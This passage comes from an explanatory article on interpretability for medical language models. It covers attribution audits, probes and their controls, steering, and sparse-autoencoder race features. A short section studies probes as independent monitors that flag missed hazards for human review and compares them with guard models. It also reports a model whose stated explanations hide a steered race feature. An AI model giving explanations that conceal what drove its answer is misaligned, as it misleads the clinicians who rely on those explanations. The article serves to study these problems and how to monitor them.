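*I*(fever, no travel) = 2.5 − 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.3

Just over half of the total therefore comes from the combination. Shapley values split this amount equally between the two findings, so fever scored 1 + 0.65 and the travel history 0.2 + 0.65. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell that the travel history matters mainly alongside fever.

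A large interaction can be correct. If malaria is on the list, the lack of recent travel makes it a less likely cause of the fever, and the margin for influenza should rise. Interactions can also arise when a model treats each finding separately. Suppose influenza has two equally close rivals and each finding rules out one of them. Either finding alone leaves the other rival in place, so the margin rises only when both are present.

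A rash is irrelevant to a hernia but important in lupus, so Liao and colleagues judge each finding in relation to a particular diagnosis and its alternatives. This is harder than judging phrases in a legal case. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) describes an earlier use of the same formula in law, where experts could mark some phrases as forbidden for judging a defendant, such as those describing another person's actions. The models' correct judgments often rested partly on these phrases.

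The audit covered five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots: Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-4B, BioMistral-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B. Liao and colleagues selected eight units from each of 500 cases in DDXPlus, which lists symptoms and history in structured form. They also used 200 written case descriptions from CupCase and 200 from MedCase, with six units per case. Scoring every combination of units takes about 154,000 prompts per model. They then computed interactions among up to three units and automatically sorted the strong ones by likely mechanism.

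Accuracy on DDXPlus ranged from 54.6% for BioMistral to 74.0% for OpenBioLLM. Liao and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model uses evidence, partly because the models rank differently on the two measures. The rankings support this only weakly, because findings that plausibly supported the correct diagnosis accounted for 40.9% to 43.9% of total interaction strength in all five models, a range too narrow to show much about which model uses evidence best. Averaged over the models, another 47.1% came from findings that favoured a competing diagnosis or cancelled each other out, as one would expect when several diseases share symptoms. Suspicious uses of negated or absent findings accounted for 2.2%.

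### Eleven invalid interactions out of 130

Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus. They didn't know which model had produced an interaction or how the researchers' rules had labelled it.

| Automatic label | Valid | Questionable | Invalid or shortcut-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the correct diagnosis | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict or cancellation | 36 | 4 | 0 |
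| Background or history | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse of a negated or absent finding | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 8 | 11 |

All 11 invalid interactions involved negated or absent findings. In some, "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, the absence of peeling skin supported an inguinal hernia.

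Other studies have found that models struggle with negative statements. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of questions about narrative guidelines correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose answer was "no". In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), which tests models on chest X-rays, MedGemma was especially likely to choose "No evidence of" a finding that was present.

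The table's invalid rate of 8.5% (11 of 130) applies only to the reviewed sample, because Liao and colleagues deliberately included a large share of suspicious interactions to give the reviewers enough to judge. The suspicious group, misuse of negated findings, accounts for 15% of the sample but only 2.5% of all strong interactions. If 11 in 20 of that group were invalid, as in the sample, the invalid ones would make up about 1.4% of all strong interactions. That figure is a guess, because the reviewers saw particularly strong examples. They found no invalid cases among the other 110 interactions, but if those were a random sample, the upper bound on their invalid rate would still be about 2.7%, so most invalid interactions could lie outside the suspicious group. None of these percentages is a share of patients or diagnoses, since one case can contain dozens of interactions.

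Liao and colleagues report that agreement between the five reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two graders), was 0.82. This looks too high. All five gave the same label to 77% of items. If about 85% of their labels were "valid", as in the final results, kappa could not be above about 0.65.

Single-finding attribution recovered none of the 11 invalid interactions, and examining pairs recovered 4. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since they had found all 11 by examining sets of up to three units. A search limited to single findings can't return a combination, so the result means that none of the 11 was the effect of one finding alone. A single-finding score might still have shown that the travel history mattered, but not which other findings it was acting with. The fuller search needs 93 prompts for a case with eight units,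 compared with 9 for single findings.

Deleting findings caused some of the suspicious interactions. When the researchers wrote "not specified" instead of removing a finding, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5. They therefore recommend treating an interaction as a failure only if it persists under different wordings, different orders of the options and both ways of hiding a finding. In a set of 300 suspicious interactions, these checks left 120 and raised the share judged invalid from 55% to 80%. The checks also removed about 69 of the 165 invalid interactions, so a developer who wants to find as many problems as possible should keep all 300.

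### An implausible influence need not decide the answer

In one hernia case, skin findings interacted with abdominal pain and pain on effort to support the diagnosis, which makes no clinical sense. But when Liao and colleagues removed the skin findings, the margin for hernia rose by 2.25 and its rank stayed the same. The skin findings were therefore not necessary for the model's answer, and their net effect had been to reduce the margin for hernia.

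Removing a finding from the full record removes its own effect and every interaction that contains it, so a finding can support a diagnosis in one combination and still weaken it overall. In an invented example, the skin findings lower the margin by 3 on their own and raise it by 0.75 in combination with abdominal pain. Their total effect is −2.25, even though the interaction is positive.

Skin findings in an influenza case had a similar effect. Removing them raised the margin by 3.75, apparently because they had drawn the model towards allergic or skin diseases. Liao and colleagues call such findings distractors. The interactions alone could not have revealed this effect, so a researcher who finds an implausible interaction should also remove the finding from the full case.

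Even a very large effect may leave the answer unchanged. When the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, the margin for that diagnosis fell by 9.50 in Qwen2.5, but myasthenia gravis remained the top choice. In BioMistral, a smaller fall of 6.13 was enough to change the top diagnosis. Family history is relevant to this disease, but the models may have given too much weight to the disease's name appearing in the record.

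A larger test on 86 DDXPlus records suggests that implausible influences rarely decide the answer. Removing or rewriting the travel history changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in 0.7% of cases with a strong travel effect. The figure was 4.6% for skin findings in hernia cases. However, Liao and colleagues included only cases that the model had originally diagnosed correctly, so they left out the cases that matter most for safety, in which an irrelevant finding had already led the model to the wrong diagnosis.

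### Right diagnoses reached from the wrong evidence

A model that reaches the right diagnosis for a poor reason may fail when the decisive finding changes. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for this failure with 5,383 pairs of cases based on DDXPlus. Each pair has an original case and an altered copy, in which they replaced the findings that distinguished the correct diagnosis from a close rival, so that the rival became correct. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original correctly, it gave the same, now wrong, diagnosis to the altered case 51.9% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share, which they call the bias trap rate, was 60.9%.

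GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but got both cases right in only 15.8% of pairs. Most of its correct diagnoses therefore didn't depend on the distinguishing findings as they should have. The test is hard because the remaining findings in the altered cases still fitted the original diagnosis. But the altered cases seem mostly sound, since physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them. Newer models may do better.

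A model can also reach a correct diagnosis before it has enough evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed a model the findings in 1,050 published cases one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point at which the evidence ruled out all but one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

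Models were especially likely to answer too early when set to reason at length first. With this setting on, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early in 94.1% of cases and was right in 36.8% of those it answered, so at least 84% of its correct diagnoses came before the evidence was sufficient. When Feng and colleagues made models wait until the marked point in cases they had answered too early, accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

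The marked point is a strict standard for emergencies. A doctor who waited to rule out every alternative to a heart attack would treat it too late, and it can be right to send a patient to hospital even when the risk is only a few per cent. A diagnosis made before the marked point is more worrying when the model could safely have asked for another test.

### When a closed model returns only text

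The audit by Liao and colleagues needs the probability of every answer option, which some closed products don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that gradients are also unavailable through commercial interfaces. A tester can still change the input and observe the replies, and the attribution method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) requires only that.

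Replies also vary by chance, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, collect many replies to the original prompt and many to a version with one word replaced by a similar one. They compare the differences between the two sets with the differences within the original set, which serve as the noise floor.

Rauba and colleagues compare replies by meaning, so two wordings of the same recommendation count as alike. This measure may be too crude for triage. "Call an ambulance now" and "Call an ambulance if it gets worse" are similar sentences, but the difference could be fatal. A tester can instead have clinicians or a validated LLM judge sort the replies by urgency, then compare how often each level of care appears.

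These frequencies can replace the missing probabilities, though they are less precise. Suppose a chatbot recommends an ambulance in 35 of 100 replies to the full heartburn message and in 20 of 100 when the jaw pain is left out. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Interactions are harder to estimate because they combine more frequencies. With 100 replies to each version, the margin of error can reach about 20 points for a pair of findings and 28 for a set of three. Testing every set of up to three findings out of eight would take 9,300 replies per case. The tester should also use the frequencies rather than their logarithms, because a diagnosis that never appears in 100 replies has a frequency of zero, and zero has no logarithm.

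Testers can reduce the work by choosing a few suspicious combinations in advance, or by using a test that requires only the final decision. Feng and colleagues took the second approach with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. They changed the order of the findings before the marked point, and the outcome changed in 44.5% of cases. The model gave no diagnosis in 59.8% of the original cases, so some of these changes may have been between answering and not answering. The result shows that the model's decisions depended on the order of the findings, but it does not show which findings were responsible.

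## Probing: what a model encodes but does not say

Attribution may show that jaw pain hardly affected a chatbot's advice to the 61-year-old with heartburn. It can't show whether the model's internal state distinguished her message from ordinary complaints of heartburn, so researchers try to find that out with a probe. If the model encodes the distinction, a developer could try to make the model act on it, or use it to alert a nurse.

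### How researchers train a probe

A probe needs one activation per message, but a model computes one for every word position in every layer. The researcher therefore picks a layer and either averages over the positions or takes the last one, where the model is about to begin its reply. Training then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + λ|*w*|²

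Here *y* is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "emergency". The sum grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 3,584 numbers in each activation. A probe with that many weights can almost always separate 400 training messages perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its score on unseen messages is informative. When cases are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the cases into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every case has a score from a probe that didn't train on it.

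Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one, which slightly overstates the probe's performance. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a study of probes that detect harmful actions by AI agents, avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer and the regularisation penalty, then scoring the test set once.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

An activation holds much information about the text that produced it. A probe could probably detect that the patient had been carrying shopping, but this wouldn't show that the advice depended on it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* warns that probes show what could be done with a model's activations, not necessarily what the model does with them, and recommends checking with causal interventions such as steering.

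Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the model's advice depended only on the first. If emergencies produced activations near (1, 4) and other messages produced ones near (1, 0), a probe could identify every emergency from the second number, but the model would give everyone the same advice. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes them as rich and redundant compared with the model's output.

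*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used two probes, one trained to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the answer the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate. Both answers could be decoded from the model's activations, even when the model chose the wrong one.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares a probe's labels for 920 queries, on three scales, with the labels Llama 3.1 8B wrote when asked to classify the same queries. Only the probe got all three labels right for 29.6% of queries, and only the model did for 3.6%. But the model was given just four examples to learn the labels from, and a probe usually trains on many more.

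### Controls for a probe

One control is to train the same kind of probe on shuffled or random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang used random labels and subtracted the control probe's accuracy from the real probe's. They called the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, mainly reward memorisation and bear little resemblance to real language.

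Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut. Suppose most of the emergencies in a data set come from a hospital that writes its notes in capital letters. A probe can score well by detecting capitals. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between capitals and emergencies, so the control probe scores 0.5 and the real one looks excellent.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better shuffled-label control. Success rates differed between positions in the text, so the probes could have exploited a hidden state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so that the control probes could use only position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Clinical researchers can similarly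 shuffle labels within each hospital, or train the probe on one hospital's notes and test it on another's.

A word-count baseline is a classifier that receives only the number of times each word occurs in a message. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model encodes more than word counts. Scoring above chance is not enough either, because probes can extract significant information even from random features (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

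Counterfactual pairs are an even stricter test. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) counts an answer as encoded only if the probe reads that answer, reads the opposite one after a minimal edit that reverses the answer, and beats control directions, which must stay at chance. If a probe signals an emergency for the heartburn message, it should stop when an edit makes the symptoms plainly harmless.

### 400 cases and a claimed gap of 53 points

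Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) tested whether a clinical language model acts on what a probe can read. They used 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as anaphylaxis, a drug interaction, an overdose in a child or a breach of privacy. One physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case.

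Qwen 2.5 7B received a prompt with a patient's message, described as shared by a care coordinator, and had to judge whether the message contained a clinical hazard that required action. The model answered in free text because a multiple-choice format can change triage results. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tries to locate this effect inside a model. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases, a specificity of 84.4%.

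The researchers also trained probes at all 28 layers. The best, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted 45.1% from 98.2% and called the result a 53-point "knowledge-action gap".

That subtraction mixes two measures, since sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. If the probe's scores followed bell curves, a threshold that allowed one false alarm per thousand harmless cases would give the probe a sensitivity of about 45%. Subtracting that from the probe's own AUROC would give a gap of 53 points, even though both numbers describe the same probe. *Causal Tongue-Tie* instead subtracts the accuracy of the model's answers from the accuracy of the probe on the same items. Here the probe was right in 385 of 400 cases and the model in 281, a gap of 26 points.

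The model had recommended action for at least 40 of the 79 hazards it was counted as missing. Because the prompt described a care coordinator, the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognise. When Basu and colleagues improved the program, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105, and sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729. They put the remaining gap at 25 points, but they still calculated it by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC.

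To compare the probe with the model fairly, the probe's threshold should be set so that both have the same specificity before their sensitivities are compared. The study doesn't do this, but the probe's 15 errors allow a rough comparison. Its sensitivity was at least 129/144, or 89.6%, even if every error was a missed hazard, and its specificity was at least 241/256, or 94.1%, even if every error was a false alarm. The model's specificity was only 84.4% even before the improved program accepted more phrases as alarms, so matching it would not push the probe's sensitivity below 89.6%. The probe's sensitivity would therefore be about 17 to 27 points higher than the model's 72.9%.

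Part of even that lead comes from the probe's training on 320 labelled cases at a time, which showed it what these physicians counted as a hazard, while the model had to infer this from the prompt. Of the 132 hazards in the physician-written cases, 37 concerned privacy or adherence to prescriptions, which many people wouldn't call clinical hazards. If somebody asked for a relative's records, the model might rightly refuse without mentioning a doctor, and the program would count that as a miss. Giving the model a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt would make the comparison fairer.

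### Could the probe have used a shortcut?

The two sources have very different shares of hazards:

| Source | Hazard | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 200 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Suppose a classifier knew only where a case came from and gave every physician-written case the higher score. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. The classifier would rank 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them correctly. In another 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, both cases come from the same source, and such ties count as half. Its AUROC would be

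(24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

The probe was not given the source of each case, but vignettes written by physicians and real messages from Medicaid patients are probably easy to tell apart. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 should therefore be compared with 0.83, the AUROC from source alone, rather than with 0.5, which is chance. The model's own answers have an AUROC of about 0.65 (with a single threshold, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity), so the source of a case predicted a hazard better than the model's answers did.

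Basu and colleagues report the model's answers separately for each source, but give only overall results for the probe. The overall AUROC still limits how poorly the probe could have done within each source. At 0.982, the probe ranked about 680 pairs of hazardous and non-hazardous cases wrongly. Even if all of those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC within that group would be about 0.92, so the probe must have detected something besides the source. The real messages form only 2,256 pairs, so by the same calculation their AUROC could be as low as 0.70. The probe could also have missed all 12 real hazards and still reached its published accuracy.

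Vocabulary is a harder shortcut to rule out. One physician wrote all 200 vignettes knowing which were meant to be dangerous, and words such as "pregnant" or "overdose" may appear mostly in the dangerous ones. The study has no baseline based on counts of each word, but its probe at layer 0 reached an AUROC of 0.964. Carpentries Incubator's *Explainability methods* follows a common convention in which layer 0 holds the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each word before any processing. Averaging these over a message gives something close to a count of each word. If the researchers instead numbered from the first processing layer, the model had still done very little processing by layer 0.

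The layer-0 probe was right in 382 cases, three fewer than the layer-23 probe, so nearly all the information that separated hazards from harmless cases was already available at layer 0. These results support the claim that the messages contained enough information for a trained classifier to recognise most hazards, and that the model did not make full use of it in its replies. This is weaker than the claim by Basu and colleagues that the model "knows that it knows" about the hazards.

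### Four attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the hazards they had missed. They first used Steerling-8B, a model that computes the strength of 33,732 named medical concepts and lets a user change those strengths. Without changes, it detected 51 of the 144 hazards. They then changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and tested the effect on the physician-written cases.

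The other three attempts used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and raised the top 20 to their average level in detected cases. In the remaining two, they subtracted the average activation for the 79 missed hazards from the average for the 65 detected ones, and added the resulting direction to the activation at the last word position. They called this activation patching at layer 22 and a truthfulness separator vector at layer 23.

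| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high natural level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
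| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The concepts carried little useful information, since 99.92% of their strengths were below 0.01 and the strengths of the chosen ones hardly differed between detected and missed hazards.

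No answer changed category when the researchers raised the sparse autoencoder's features, even to double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated. A fault in the code could also explain the result, and this is worth checking because even a small push in a random direction changed 14 answers. The autoencoder was also poor. It had fewer than four training words or word-pieces for each of its 16,384 features, and about 1,455 features were active at a time, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder. Many of the 3,695 "hazard" features may simply distinguish physician-written cases from real messages.

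The last two attempts are almost the same experiment at neighbouring layers, so their similar results don't confirm each other. At strength 1, they did no better than a random direction. At high strength they helped, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

The best result, 19 corrections for 4 broken detections, may overstate or understate what steering can do. At least 40 of the 79 "missed" cases already had a suitable reply, so some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of phrasing. The mislabelled cases also affected the direction, which may partly separate "call your doctor" from "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty count affects original and steered replies alike, but the direction was still calculated from the wrong groups, and one calculated from the right groups might have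 worked better. On the other hand, they derived and tested the direction on the same cases, which favours success. They also give no count of false alarms on harmless cases after steering with these directions, so a model that sent everybody to hospital would have scored perfectly in this table.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers one reason why steering can fail when the information is present. A layer may hold the information in a form that needs further nonlinear processing before it can affect the output, and adding a fixed direction doesn't supply that processing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information, because other directions may still carry it. Researchers can train a new probe after the deletion to check whether any of the information remains.

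The four attempts do not show whether retraining would work. Basu and colleagues recommend trying it, since training can change how a model turns its internal state into a reply.

### Models that find the warning signs but misjudge the urgency

Researchers can look for a similar gap without a probe by asking a model to extract the important facts and, separately, to decide what to do. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, showed six models conversations between a nurse and a patient, one part at a time, and asked them to assign an urgency level from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with the correct levels using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more. On 50 conversations in which models and clinicians could choose when to decide, three emergency clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and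 the best model scored 0.295.

The models' decisions depended mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. But those later turns did contain warning signs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were asked to list them, and agreed on an average of 3.8 signs in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. In four open models, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of 2 to 6.

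Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. Their evidence for these two claims comes largely from different models, since the probabilities were available only for the open models and the warning signs came from the closed ones. Asking for warning signs also gave the models a cue about what to look for, much as labels do for a probe. Still, the finding suggests changes a developer could try, such as having the model list the warning signs before it decides. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not raise their scores overall.

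### Does a probe work on other questions?

A probe that works only on the cases its developers collected is of little use to a hospital. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how well medical probes transfer. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They then asked four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether it actually was.

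On unseen questions in textbook style, the average AUROC was 0.775. It fell when the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Patient's wording | −0.05 |
| Internet slang | −0.08 |
| Clinical shorthand | −0.14 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA | −0.21 |

MMLU-medical and MedMCQA are other collections of exam questions. On MedMCQA the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, little better than chance. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so the format did not explain the low scores. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the scores were low because the question writers devised the wrong answers differently. If they are right, the probes had partly learned to recognise the wrong answers typical of MedQA.

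They also applied the probes to 84 questions that the public had posted online. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.680 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.542 for the smallest model. Across the main tests, the probes tended to reject correct statements that contained an explicit negation. Negated findings also caused all the invalid interactions that reviewers identified in the audit by Liao and colleagues.

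A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, which Mishra and colleagues take as confirmation that the real probes detect correctness. This control rules out memorisation, but the MedMCQA result shows that a probe can pass it and still depend heavily on its data set.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the probe with the models' own answers, which bears directly on the claimed gap. They recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. For the two smallest models, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher than that of these probabilities. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in which Basu and colleagues found their gap, the difference was within 0.01, and for Llama 3 8B there was none. Judging an answer is a different task from spotting a hazard, but on this task the probe added almost nothing to what the larger models' own answer probabilities showed.

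### Probes as warning monitors

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review. This is more promising than using it as proof of the model's competence, because a monitor can work whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe only has to be right often enough, and someone has to act on its warnings in time.

Suppose 10,000 messages contain 600 hazards, the same rate as in the real messages, and the model misses 160 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of hazards and raises false alarms on 6% of harmless messages would flag about 1,100 messages, about half of which would be real hazards. It would flag 144 of the 160 missed hazards if its errors were unrelated to the model's, but far fewer if both failed on the same unusually worded messages. A tester should therefore report the share of the model's misses that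 the monitor catches, because the monitor's overall sensitivity does not show it.

The monitor also needs a threshold, and one that works well for one kind of text may be useless for another. For one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing. The scores were also unreliable as probabilities, differing from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. A standard correction reduced this gap to about 0.14. They conclude that a probe can be a useful monitor on the kind of data it was trained on, but that an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is not enough to protect patients.

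Some evidence from outside medicine supports using probes as monitors. In *Agent Safety From Within*, probes detected unsafe behaviour by agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which are language models built to flag unsafe content. A hospital should also compare a medical monitor with simpler alternatives, including a word-count classifier and a second question to the model, such as "Could this message describe an emergency?" If the word-count classifier does as well, the hospital can use it instead, with any product. But a probe can raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

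A hospital can't read the activations of a closed chatbot, but it could run an open model on the same messages and probe that model's activations instead. This works because a monitor only needs to recognise dangerous messages and doesn't need to show what the chatbot has computed.

Either way, the hospital would have to test the monitor on its own messages. The 12 real hazards in the study by Basu and colleagues are far too few to estimate the miss rate well. Even if the probe had caught all 12, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 22%. To lower that bound to about 5%, the probe would have to catch 60 real hazards without a miss. Physicians would have to label about 1,000 messages to find that many, if real hazards were as common as in the study's messages.

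## Attribution to features inside the model, and the model's own explanations

A probe can serve as a monitor even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. But to explain an answer, researchers must find something inside the model that affected that answer. They often search the features of a sparse autoencoder, because a feature may correspond to something a clinician would recognise, such as chest pain or a patient's race.

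### How researchers find, label and test a feature

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *h* into feature strengths and then rebuilds the activation from them. In the standard form, which *LangFIR* (2026) sets out, the strength of feature *i* is

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a learned list of weights and *c*ᵢ a constant. The feature stays at zero unless the activation matches its weights closely enough. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

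|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

*SteerRM* (2026) gives the same objective. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but loses more information. The formula does not determine what a feature will mean.

People or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and labels based on general text can mislead in medicine. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, checked labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, against hospital notes. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on mentions of heart-valve replacements, and another labelled as relating to highway development was active on words such as "bypass". So they had Llama 3.1-70B write new labels from clinical passages,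 and scored each label by how well a language model could use it to tell passages that activated the feature from passages that did not.

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. The feature may not cause the answer, but simply be active alongside another feature that does. Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causal test for features that researchers have already labelled. Researchers can also remove a feature by setting it to zero. If the probability of ambulance advice then stays at 0.90 on a message about a heart attack, the feature was not necessary for that advice, perhaps because other features carry the same information.

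### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace looked for features linked to race in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or white, and recorded the highest strength each feature reached in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict race from these strengths, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. In both models, the most predictive feature concerned African-American identity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

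Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the full probe must have relied on other information too. Much of the single feature's score may still come from explicit mentions. If one in eight summaries described a Black patient and nearly all mentions concerned Black patients (both are guesses), about a third of Black patients' summaries would mention race. A classifier that detected only those mentions would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

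The passages that activated the feature included the words "Black" and "African-American", and mentioned conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. They also mentioned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in a larger model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B.

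To test whether the feature affected the output, they raised its strength and rebuilt the activation:

*f*′ᵣ = *f*ᵣ + α · *f*ₘₐₓ

*h*′ = *Wf*′ + *b*

Here *r* is the race feature, *f*ₘₐₓ is the strength of the strongest feature for the same input, and *W* contains the directions of all the features. The value of α was 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one. If the strongest feature had a strength of 100, the race feature's strength would increase by 3 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one.

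The models read accounts of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

These results probably overstate the effect of the word "Black" in a note. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength α on 100 separate cases by dividing the share of "Yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become, so the procedure favoured strengths that produced predictions of belligerence. The feature is also active on incarceration and gunshot wounds, so raising it may have suggested violence directly. The comparison with white identity doesn't rule this out, because the "white" features came from later layers and were also active on phrases such as "white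 blood cell".

The prompt required the model to begin by naming the patient's race, and the steered models usually wrote that the patient was Black before they answered. That statement could also have influenced the answer. The researchers could check this by starting the reply with "Race: African American" without changing the activations.

None of the explanations that followed gave race as a reason. In one example, the unsteered model wrote that the note did not mention race and answered "No". After steering, it described the patient as African American, answered "Yes", and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A clinician who read only that explanation could not tell that changing a race-related feature had reversed the answer.

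### Removing race features

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. In their first test, the models generated 500 patients with each condition. The share of generated patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse, from 85% to 52% for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and from 99% to 73% for uterine fibroids. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the shares less, to 64%, 71% and 84%. A lower share is better only until it matches the true share of patients with that condition who are Black, which they don't report.

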